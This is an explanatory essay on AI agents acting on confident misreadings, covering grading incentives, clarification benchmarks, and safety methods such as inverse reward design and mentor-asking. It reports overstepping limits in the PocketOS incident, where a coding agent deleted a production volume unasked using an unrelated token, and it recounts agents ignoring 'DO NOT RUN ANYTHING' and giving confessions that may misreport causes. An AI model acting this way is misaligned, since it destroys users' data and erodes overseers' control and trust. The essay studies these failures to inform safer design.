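Language models seldom express doubt, even though they may have some information about which of their answers are doubtful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how developers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with any chance $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model scores best by always guessing. Of ten popular tests the paper examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These nine included SWE-bench, in which a model must fix real software problems and is graded only on whether its fix passes the software's tests.

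Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than $t$ confident, a wrong answer should lose it $t/(1-t)$ points, because

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad p > t.$$

For a threshold of 90%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score from answering is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$ point, so it does better to say that it doesn't know. The architect's assistant faced the same kind of choice, since it would lose a million units for misreading the instruction and only 10 for asking a question. A test that doesn't penalize wrong answers rewards a model for acting as though misreading an instruction did no more harm than asking about it.

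Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, add that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for asking for clarification. They also show that the ranking of two OpenAI models depends on the grading. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. When the researchers stated a scoring rule in each question, GPT-5-mini was also more accurate than o4-mini.

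In another experiment, four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) had to answer each question twice and withhold the answer if the two disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. A developer who chose between versions only by how many questions they got right would therefore reject this precaution.

The argument about incentives is convincing and the mathematics is hard to dispute, but neither paper measures how much of today's overconfidence comes from grading. Developers can also reward a model at other points in its training for admitting doubt, and GPT-5-mini's behaviour suggests that some do.

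A model may be able to tell when it is guessing, as a student in an exam usually can. Suppose the architect's assistant assigns a probability of only 60% to its reading of "old" but deletes the drawings anyway because training has rewarded it for finishing tasks. The architect loses as much as she would if the assistant had been sure. But someone could use the 60% to stop the assistant, for example with a threshold like the one Plaut and colleagues set. This wouldn't work with an assistant that was sure, because it would give no sign of trouble.

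### Why wishes are harder than facts

All these measurements rely on an answer key. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their account leaves out errors that no one can judge from the question and answer alone. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and the model gives an answer about mobile phones, which may be entirely accurate but isn't what the user wanted.

"Clear out the old files" has the same problem. Two people can type those words and want different things, so researchers have no single correct reading to put in an answer key. In principle, an assistant could still be calibrated across users. If 90% of the people who say this mean files that nobody has opened for years, then the assistant should be 90% confident in that reading, even though that reading is wrong for the architect. But to check the figure, researchers would have to find out what each person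 meant, and people may not know until they find something missing. User ratings are a poor substitute, as Dragan's example of the hacked restaurant booking showed.

Pre-training helps a model more with common knowledge than with one person's wishes. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the share of facts a pre-trained model gets wrong should be at least as large as the share that appears only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should make up at least 20% of birthdays. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear over and over. What most people mean by "old files" is similarly common knowledge, but what this architect wants done with her first drawings is more like a birthday that appears nowhere in the text. The assistant can't work out what she wants from general patterns, but it can ask her.

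Results from Plaut and colleagues hint that confidence is less informative when a question depends on what someone meant. One of their five question sets, WinoGrande, consists of sentences whose meaning depends on which of two people or things a word refers to. In one, Neil tells Craig that "he" has to look after a child, and "he" could be either man. The models answered WinoGrande about as accurately as the other sets, but AUROC averaged only 58%, compared with 67 to 72% elsewhere. GPT-4 Turbo reached 78%, so stronger models may overcome the difficulty. These results are weak evidence about how models handle unclear wishes, because WinoGrande's questions have official answers and its designers meant them to be tricky.

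### What models do when part of an instruction is missing

Researchers can create an *underspecified instruction*, one that leaves open something the person cares about, by removing part of a complete instruction. Because they know what they removed, they can check whether a model detects what is missing.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) includes questions that leave out what they refer to. Some models asked for the missing information. Others guessed what the question referred to and answered, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers (5.7%) first mentioned an assumption or pointed out that something was missing. The other 444 gave users no warning that the model had filled a gap.

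The wording of the answers wasn't much help. Models hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Across both kinds of question, three quarters of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but the AUROC for wording was only 56%. On this evidence, someone who relies on hedges to spot a model's mistakes will miss most of them.

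Coding agents write and change software on their own over many steps, so they have more opportunity to ask about unclear instructions and can do more damage if they don't. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed information from the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench, and tested whether models could detect that an instruction was incomplete, ask about the right thing and use the answer. When the models interacted with a simulated user about an incomplete instruction, they obtained vital information and performed up to 74% better than without interaction. But they struggled to tell incomplete instructions from complete ones, so their main weakness was recognising when to ask.

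How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on the software around it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents vague instructions for running and maintaining computer systems, such as an order that didn't specify which failed workspace to act on. When an agent took no action, it almost always asked the user a question or stopped silently, rather than refusing outright. The same model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked about three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex software as in a program called OpenCode. The paper conjectures that Codex makes the option to ask more prominent, perhaps by providing a tool for it.

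If different software can triple the number of questions a model asks, then some of its failures to ask in OpenCode can't have come from an inability to notice that an instruction was unclear. A low rate of asking is therefore evidence of overconfidence only if the agent had an easy way to ask.

The paper also explains that a missing target tends to produce a question because the agent can see several workspaces and knows it must choose one. The architect's instruction has no such visible gap. Under the assistant's reading, "old files" picks out a definite set of files, and nothing on the drive shows that she meant a different set. Tests that delete a necessary detail may therefore overstate how well models notice unclear instructions that seem complete.

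A fair test of whether an agent notices gaps in its instructions must also count needless questions, because otherwise an agent that always asked would pass. *CONTRA* (2026) does this for coding agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. ClarifyGPT, which writes several programs from the same instruction and asks about any differences in what they do, asks many unnecessary questions. The paper's own method, which tries to select only questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour, did best with all four agents.

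*CONTRA* ranks methods by the F1 score, a standard measure that combines the share of necessary questions the agent asked, $r$, with the share of its questions that were necessary, $s$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2rs}{r+s}.$$

Suppose ten questions are necessary. An agent that asks two of them and no others has $r = 0.2$ and $s = 1$. An agent that asks all ten plus 40 needless ones has $r = 1$ and $s = 0.2$. Both have an F1 score of 0.33, but at the values assumed for the architect, the second agent is safer, because 40 needless questions do 400 units of harm, while one missed question can do a million. F1 is therefore misleading where people can't undo a mistake, though it is a sensible measure for everyday programming, where they usually can.

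Some tests tell the agent to look for gaps in its instructions, which makes them easier than ordinary use. *ClarEval* (2026) tells a coding assistant to ask questions when a task is ambiguous or lacks critical details. *SWE-Clar* (2026) requires an agent to question a simulated client before building a piece of software, and then to finish without further help. A good result in either test would show that an agent can ask well when told to, but few users tell it to. Other tests could copy *SWE-Clar* in scoring the agent's understanding of the requirements separately from the finished software, which lets researchers distinguish an agent that misread the client from one that understood but wrote bad code.

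### Steady errors and random ones

In all these tests, an agent that misreads an instruction once might read it correctly on the next attempt. That matters for the larger danger, because a plan that does great harm through many steps has to keep going in the same wrong direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how consistent models' errors are. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into *bias*, the part that is the same every time, and *variance*, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

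$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

They call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. Suppose the architect ran her assistant many times on identical copies of her drive, and it deleted the drawings in a fraction $q$ of the runs. If a deletion counts as an error of 1 and keeping the drawings as 0, the average error is $q$, the squared bias is $q^2$, the variance is $q(1-q)$, and the error-incoherence is $1-q$.

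| Runs that delete the drawings | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% | 18% |

Running the assistant twice and comparing the results, as Kalai and colleagues did with factual questions, can't catch a misreading that the assistant makes every time, because the results will match.

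Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general knowledge questions, on SWE-bench, and on multiple-choice questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain part of this, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, though they were about as accurate.

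Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more systematic than those of smaller ones on easy questions, but about as random or more so on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their systematic error (bias) fell faster than their random error (variance), which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

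If future systems fail in the same way, they are less likely to pursue one wrong reading through a long campaign. Hägele and colleagues expect failures that look more like industrial accidents. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Such an accident can still be a catastrophe. Random errors also add up when many people use the same system. If the architect's assistant deletes irreplaceable files in 10% of runs, a thousand people with similar drives will lose about a hundred sets of files. Averaging many attempts reduces variance, but an agent usually can't do that with actions it can't undo, such as deleting these files.

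The measurements also don't rule out that an AI steadily pursues a wrong goal within a single run, because variance here means differences between runs. An assistant might settle on the wrong meaning of "old" in half its runs, more or less by chance, and then follow that meaning consistently through thousands of deletions. Its error-incoherence would be 50%, but in each bad run it would behave exactly like a system with one fixed wrong goal. Coding agents are exposed to this problem because, as *CONTRA* notes, later work may build on an assumption that nobody noticed at the start. To rule out the problem, researchers would have to test whether an agent's reading of its instructions changes during a run as well as between runs.

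The choice of tasks limits the result further. Bias is the distance from a correct answer, so Hägele and colleagues mostly used tasks that have one, such as a multiple-choice key or a set of software tests. For open-ended safety questions, they could measure only how much the answers varied, not how much of the error was systematic. The answers varied a lot, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time to a question about being disconnected. The research also dates from summer 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

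Hägele and colleagues believe the goals in their tasks had no meaningful errors, but a confident misreading often starts from an instruction or a training goal that leaves out part of what people want. They divide bias into the model's departure from the goal its developers trained it on and that goal's departure from what the developers intended. More capable models should have less variance and follow their training goal more closely, but neither improvement corrects the goal. Where developers have specified the goal badly, the researchers worry that the second kind of error, which a system repeats every time, would come to dominate.

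## What has happened when AI agents acted on wrong assumptions?

Researchers who test an agent know what they left out of its instructions, but after a real accident people have to reconstruct what the agent assumed, and those involved may disagree. One such accident was a deletion in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and customers. The company's founder and its hosting company, Railway, both gave unusually detailed public accounts of what happened.

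### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Software companies usually test changes in a *staging* environment, a test version of their system, before making them in the *production* environment that customers use. PocketOS was using Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, in staging. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane says the agent was doing a routine task when it found that some login details didn't match. Nobody had told it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which the cloud provider Railway keeps a customer's data.

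To do that, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and Crane says he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent used the token to send Railway a single command, which Railway's system carried out without requiring confirmation. It took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the production database and backups.

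The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Neither Crane's post nor Railway's account explains how a task in staging led the agent to a production volume.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some new customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them. When Crane published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the remaining data.

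On Sunday, Crane announced that the data was back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes him as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had restored it within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also said it took 30 minutes, counting from when he and Crane got in touch. But Crane wrote in his first post that he had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion and got a reply. If so, the 30-minute restoration seems to have been delayed by nearly two days.

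### Where the accounts differ

Railway gave its account the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, one of its engineers. Railway's account contradicts Crane's first post on several points.

| Question | Crane, 25 April | Abdelwahab, 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| Could PocketOS have used a weaker token? | No, every token gives full access | Yes, but Railway didn't make it obvious which one to pick |
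| What happened to the backups? | The deletion wiped them, except for one from three months earlier | They looked unavailable, and Railway keeps further copies at another site |
| How much data came back? | Nothing from the last three months | All of it |

Accounts of the data loss differ mostly because Crane wrote his before the recovery. Some news reports kept to his first version. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover data from recent months, and the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says the data came back "apparently in full". Crane confirmed the recovery, but the claim that nothing was missing comes from Railway.

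Crane had good reason to believe the backups were gone. Railway's documentation said that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, shows an employee telling another customer, who had lost a volume around 13 April, that the same command deletes immediately and permanently. The exchange does not indicate whether an AI agent sent that customer's command.

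Crane and Abdelwahab are each partly right about the token. Crane claims that Railway's tokens can't be limited by environment. Abdelwahab says that one type can, and a token limited to staging should have protected a production volume. But Crane also complained that tokens aren't limited to one kind of operation, such as changing web addresses, and none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists has that limit.

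It is less clear what the agent had been told. The OECD's summary says it misinterpreted its task, whereas Crane says it ignored his rules. One rule, written in capitals with an expletive, was never to guess. Another, as the agent quoted it, forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume through Railway isn't a git command, so the agent didn't break this rule as worded. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, which is based on an interview in which Crane showed his rules file on screen, describes a broader ban on destructive commands, which the deletion clearly broke.

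The rule against guessing applies on either account, but it does little about overconfidence, because an agent that is sure a deletion will affect only the staging environment doesn't realise it is guessing.

### Which kind of mistake was it?

PocketOS wanted to keep its customers' bookings, and nothing suggests that the agent thought otherwise. If the agent's explanation is accurate, its main error was about how Railway's system worked. In Christiano's terms, it failed to foresee a side effect, which is different from failing to see that Crane would mind. Asking Crane whether he wanted to keep his production data would not have corrected the agent's mistake about Railway.

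That doesn't explain everything the agent did. Nobody had asked for a deletion, even within staging, and the agent used a token that PocketOS had created for something else. It may have misread how much freedom Crane was giving it, which would be a mistake about what a person wants. Abdelwahab leans towards this view, writing that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, that the interpretation can drift, and that this agent came to treat deletion as a reasonable step. But an agent that understood the limits and ignored them could have left the same record.

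So the agent misread a fact and probably broke a rule, and it may also have misread what Crane wanted. Asking "May I delete this volume?" would have helped whichever of these was the cause, because Crane could have said no without knowing the agent's reason. Even a small doubt was reason enough to ask, as with the architect's drawings.

Other incidents are harder to classify because less is known about them. The loss of Nick Davidov's family photos seems to have happened because the system misread a fact, but that interpretation relies on his account and the system's own message.

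Crane's post also lists earlier accidents with Cursor. In December 2025, he writes, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. Those words are hard to misread, so the agent seems to have understood the instruction but not followed it. Software should also have blocked the commands. According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting that Cursor advertises as restricting agents to reading until the user approves a plan.

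In another of Crane's examples, a user asked Cursor to find duplicate articles, and it deleted a dissertation, applications, personal data and the operating system. If Cursor took "find" to mean "find and remove", it misread what the user wanted. But no reading of the request includes deleting the operating system, so a faulty command more likely explains at least part of the damage. Crane tells each of these stories second-hand, in a sentence or two, in a post that attacks Cursor. The stories are worth investigating, but they can't show how often agents make each kind of mistake, because people rarely publicise harmless deletions.

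### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

Much of the publicity about PocketOS came from what Crane called the agent's confession. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the principles it had violated and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of some of the details because they came from the chatbot itself.

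A language model writes an explanation the way it writes anything else, by producing text that fits what came before. If Crane asked in the same session, that text included the rules, the command, its result and a question from an unhappy user. The model could have written a convincing confession from this even if it had never made the guess it confessed to. If he asked in a new session, the model would have had only a description of the events. ServiceNow's interviewer asked Crane which he had done, but the article doesn't give his answer.

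ServiceNow concludes that an agent can give a fluent explanation that has no causal connection with what happened. It also quotes a commenter who overstates this by saying that a coding agent doesn't decide to do something and then do it, but "just outputs text". Something in the model's computation led it to send that command instead of stopping, and its later explanation may or may not describe that cause correctly.

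People can check parts of the confession against logs, such as which command the agent sent, which token it used and whether anyone had asked for a deletion. Logs can't confirm "I guessed", the part that matters most for understanding the failure, because the model could have written it whether it doubted its assumption or was almost certain of it. A confidence threshold could have prevented the deletion only if the model had doubts.

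Anything the agent wrote before it sent the command would be better evidence of why it deleted the volume than the explanation it gave Crane afterward, because the earlier text could have influenced what it did next. ServiceNow says that Crane's session log shows the chain of decisions, but doesn't reproduce the log. Researchers could also test the explanation by running the same model many times in a copy of the situation and telling it in half the runs that the volume also holds production data. If it stopped deleting the volume in those runs, that would suggest that its assumption about staging had mattered. If it deleted the volume just as often, the explanation would probably be wrong.

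### Why the harm stayed limited

Several gaps in PocketOS's and Railway's safeguards let the agent's mistake cause the loss. The token had far too many permissions and was in a file the agent could read. Customers who deleted something on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions by programs took effect at once. The backups that PocketOS knew about were on the same volume they were supposed to protect. Closing any one of these gaps might have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs.

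ServiceNow claims that only the systems around the AI model failed, not the model itself. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. A model that takes an irreversible step nobody asked for, based on something it hasn't checked, has failed by any ordinary standard. The missing safeguards determined how much damage the failure did.

The harm was limited by what people could repair afterwards, not by any caution on the agent's part. The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody had time to step in, which was Wiener's worry about fast machines. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, and payment companies and email accounts held separate records of many bookings. Most importantly, Railway still had a copy of the database. The harm was also limited because the accident affected only one small company and its customers, who could do some of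 their work by hand for a day or two.

A slightly different command might have done more lasting damage. In another thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had accidentally deleted data inside a production database asked for the same kind of recovery as PocketOS. The reply called the two situations very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway keeps a snapshot for that kind of event. If PocketOS's agent had emptied the database but left the volume in place, its assumption would have been no more mistaken, but Railway might not have been able to restore the data.

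## How can a system be made careful where its understanding runs out?

Telling a system to ask whenever it is unsure what someone wants helps when it doubts its reading, but not when it is wrongly sure, because the instruction then doesn't apply. PocketOS's rule against guessing had this weakness.

Something other than the system's own doubt may therefore have to trigger caution. Some remedies change how a system reasons from its instructions, so that it stays uncertain about anything they didn't cover. These still depend on the system's confidence, so they fail if it is too confident anyway. Other remedies make the system stop when its situation is unlike any in which a person has guided it, even if it is certain what to do. A time limit or a delay before deletion applies whatever the system believes. The less a remedy depends on confidence, the better it protects against a confident misreading,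 but it may also interrupt more work that would have gone well.

### Treating a stated goal as evidence

Alice, an engineer, programs a robot, Rob, to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a goal that rewards reaching the target quickly and penalises driving on grass. Rob does well on her test maps. Then it comes to lava, which her goal doesn't cover. If Rob follows the goal literally, it may drive straight in.

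Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use this example to introduce a method that treats a written goal as evidence of what its author wants, to be read in light of the situations she had in mind. They assume that a designer tends to write goals that work well, by her true standards, in the environment where she tests them:

$$\Pr(\text{written goal} \mid \text{true goal}) \;\propto\; e^{\beta \times (\text{true value of the behaviour it produces in testing})}.$$

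A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. The machine then uses Bayes' rule to infer the true goal from the written one.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and Alice could have written either "avoid grass" or "ignore grass". If she minds damage to grass, the resulting behaviour on her test maps is worth 8 to her with "avoid grass" and 5 with "ignore grass", so she would write "avoid grass" about 95% of the time. If she doesn't mind, the values are 8 and 10, because ignoring grass gets Rob to the target sooner, and she would write "avoid grass" about 12% of the time. Reading "avoid grass" should therefore multiply Rob's odds that she minds by about 8. But Rob should stay as unsure about lava as it was before it read the goal, because the test maps had no lava and a goal that penalised it would have produced the same behaviour as one that ignored it.

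The architect's instruction is likewise good evidence of what she wants done with the drafts and duplicates she had in mind, but very weak evidence of what she wants done with a folder that holds the only copy of something.

Doubt alone isn't enough to keep Rob out of the lava, though. Suppose each step loses Rob 1 point. The route through the lava takes four steps, one of them on lava, and the route around it takes ten. Rob thinks a step on lava might add 20, 0 or −20 points, each equally likely. On average, the route through scores −4 and the route around scores −10, so a robot that maximises the average drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot judge each route by the worst of the goals it considers possible. The route through then scores −24 and the route around still scores −10, so Rob goes around.

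A worst-case rule needs a baseline to compare options with. If staying put is worth exactly 0 under every candidate goal, Rob will move only when moving is better under all of them. If some other action has the fixed value, Rob will favour that one instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several baselines and got the best results when the robot compared its options with what it had typically encountered in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to be cautious, including the worst case for a whole route, the worst case at each point along it, and comparison with a baseline. For an assistant that clears drives, leaving a file where it is would be a natural baseline.

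They tested the method on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, and the test maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot ran into lava much less often than one that took the goal literally. It also handled a case in which lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. The literal robot relied on one of the sensors, while the cautious one headed for a target that both sensors identified.

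In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements of the ground. The method still worked fairly well when the written goal applied directly to those measurements, but less well when a classifier first labelled each patch as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had never seen lava, so it could label some of it "target", which made it harder for the robot to work out what it should be unsure about. An AI model that sorts files into "old" and "current" before it starts to plan might similarly put the architect's drawings into one of those groups and then fail to recognise that it should be cautious about them.

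The method also makes Rob avoid pleasant surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. It also requires Rob's list of possible goals to contain the true one, or something close to it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that this list can include goals the designer could not have written, so Rob can consider that Alice hates lava even if she had no way to say so. But if no goal on the list penalises lava, the worst case Rob considers won't either, and Rob will drive into it.

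### Planning for the worst credible case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the same kind of caution to everything a machine believes about the world. Their agent assigns probabilities to a list of hypotheses. It takes the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches $\beta$ (unrelated to Alice's reliability), then picks the plan whose worst outcome under those hypotheses is best.

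Suppose the architect's assistant has three hypotheses about the folder nobody has opened for six years.

| The folder holds | Probability | Value of deleting it | Value of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Drafts she might want | 7% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| The only copy of her drawings | 3% | 0 | 0.5 |

Deleting the folder is worth 0.86 on average. At 95% pessimism, the assistant considers only the two most likely hypotheses, which together have a probability of 97%. It deletes the folder because the worse of the two still gives deletion a value of 0.7. At 98%, it must also consider the hypothesis about the drawings, so it leaves the folder alone.

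If an overconfident assistant gave the drawings a one-in-a-million chance, its pessimism would have to exceed 99.9999% before they counted. So pessimism still depends on the system's confidence, though it stops a large expected gain from outweighing a small but credible chance of disaster.

Cohen and Hutter's main theorem goes further. It covers any event that has never happened before, within broad limits on how hard the event is to recognise, even if the designers can't describe it. Imagine a hypothesis that matches the true world exactly until the event happens, after which the agent never receives any reward again. As long as the event hasn't happened, this hypothesis predicts everything as well as the truth does, so no evidence can count against it. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep it under consideration, any plan that causes the event looks worthless. Let $q$ be the probability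 that the agent gives this hypothesis at the start. Then

$$\Pr(\text{the agent is never the first to cause the event}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{q}.$$

If $q$ is one in 100,000, a 99% guarantee requires pessimism of 99.99999%.

An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe. The agent lets the mentor choose the next action when it estimates that the mentor might do much better than its own cautious plan, or when every plan has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers.

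The mentor in this design acts directly rather than approving the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter note that a person might not recognise that someone else's complicated plan leads to disaster, even if they would never arrive at such a plan themselves. The architect could easily approve a 3,000-line deletion script containing a mistake she would never have made by hand.

The theorem requires the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses. To ensure this, Cohen and Hutter make the list of hypotheses so large that no real computer could run the agent. The theorem also protects against new disasters, not repeated ones, and it treats a first cure for a disease the same as a first epidemic. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism, always planning for the very worst outcome, did more harm than good.

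### Asking wherever the situation is unfamiliar

Most learning programs find out what works by trying things. Theorists judge these programs by their *regret*, which is how much worse they do than some standard, such as the best fixed strategy. Theorists are usually satisfied if average regret per decision shrinks towards zero, but a program can achieve that and still make many mistakes. A program that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions is right 99.9% of the time. If each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the program's chance of avoiding catastrophe is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000.

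Trial and error cannot reveal which action is catastrophic before somebody has tried it. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two untried actions, one unboundedly good and the other unboundedly bad. With no other information, a program can only guess which is which.

A program can also get information by asking for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes a program that can ask a mentor at any step to show it what they would do. The program never learns how risky its actions were. It aims to maximise its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, which is the product of its chances of avoiding one at each step.

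Their most important assumption is *local generalisation*. If the mentor showed the program a safe action in one situation, the same action is nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$\text{extra risk from copying the earlier action} \;\le\; L \times \text{distance between the two situations},$$

where $L$ is a constant. They also assume that the program has a list of strategies that includes the mentor's, and that this list is simple enough to learn from in the ordinary way, when no mistake is catastrophic. Without some restriction of this kind they prove a bleak result. In the worst case, any program that asks more and more rarely becomes nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where what is safe in one tells the program nothing about the next. A program that asks too seldom has to guess in most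 of them.

The algorithm has two parts. The first gives each strategy on the list a weight, asks the mentor what to do at random times, and lowers the weight of strategies that would have chosen differently. This makes wrong choices rare. The second searches the program's memory for a similar situation in which the mentor took the action the program is about to take. If there isn't one, the program asks the mentor, which limits the harm of any wrong choices that remain.

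The memory check does not depend on how sure the program is. Suppose the program is almost sure of the wrong strategy and is about to delete a patient's records. It will still stop and ask if no mentor has ever deleted anything in a comparable situation. A rule based on uncertainty would not guarantee this.

Plaut and colleagues prove that as the planned number of decisions $T$ grows, two quantities approach zero: the program's total chance of causing a catastrophe, beyond the mentor's own, and the share of decisions on which it asks for help. Designers who plan a longer run must set the program to treat fewer situations as similar from the start. The result doesn't mean that the risk declines while the program runs, as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains. That paper applies the same test of familiarity where an action can permanently change what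 happens later.

If describing a situation takes $n$ features, the extra risk shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the share of questions like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both therefore shrink more slowly when $n$ is larger.

| Features | Decisions | Share of questions | Extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1 million | 72% | 52% |
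| 10 | 1 trillion | 52% | 27% |

These figures show only how fast the bounds fall, since the constants could make the bounds themselves larger or smaller. But with ten features, which is very few for an office drive, a million times as many decisions cuts the extra risk by less than half. The result shows that asking can make learning safe in principle, but it doesn't guarantee safety in practice for a complex AI system.

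A program using local generalisation could also have deleted the architect's drawings. The folder containing them may be almost identical in age, size and date of last use to a hundred folders she had agreed to delete. A program that measures similarity by those features would delete it too. It needs a measure that places an only copy far from a duplicate, and whoever builds the measure has to realise that this difference matters.

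The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so a program that learns from a careless mentor will be careless too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a task if nobody can find a mentor who is almost always safe at it.

### When there is nobody to ask

A mentor may be asleep, too slow, or busy supervising thousands of other systems. Liaw and Plaut study a program that can't ask for help but can decline to act. Declining always scores 0, while acting can score at most 1 but can lose any amount. The program starts with a strategy that works in familiar conditions and measures how far each new situation is from them. As that distance grows, the result of acting can change only at a limited rate.

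They show that such a program can't safely learn by trying things out. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, a program that always acts at the first step can have an infinite expected loss from that step alone. But caution doesn't solve the problem if every situation is far from anything familiar, because acting might be worth 1 every time or might be disastrous, and the program has no safe way to find out which.

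Their algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar conditions, refuses to act outside it, and divides the inside into small cells. It acts in each cell until the results show that acting there is harmful, then permanently stops acting in that cell. The boundary's radius is $\ln T$, where $T$ is the number of decisions, so it is 13.8 for a million decisions and only 20.7 for a billion. If the value of acting falls by at most 1 for each unit of distance, no single mistake inside the boundary for a million decisions loses more than about 14. Over a long enough run, the algorithm's average score approaches the best possible one.

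Inside the boundary, the algorithm learns by acting. If the architect's folder fell there, the program would delete it and only then start learning that such deletions are bad. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that a long enough run can make up for any mistake in their model, so mistakes are irreparable only relative to the length of the run. The algorithm therefore avoids ruinous losses but not every permanent one. Its designers must also know in advance how quickly results can change with distance. A program that always declines outside the boundary may also turn down a lot of useful work.

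Doing nothing also has to be safe. It is safe for an assistant looking at an old folder, but not for a car in the fast lane or a system that balances a power grid.

### Can a system tell that a situation is unfamiliar?

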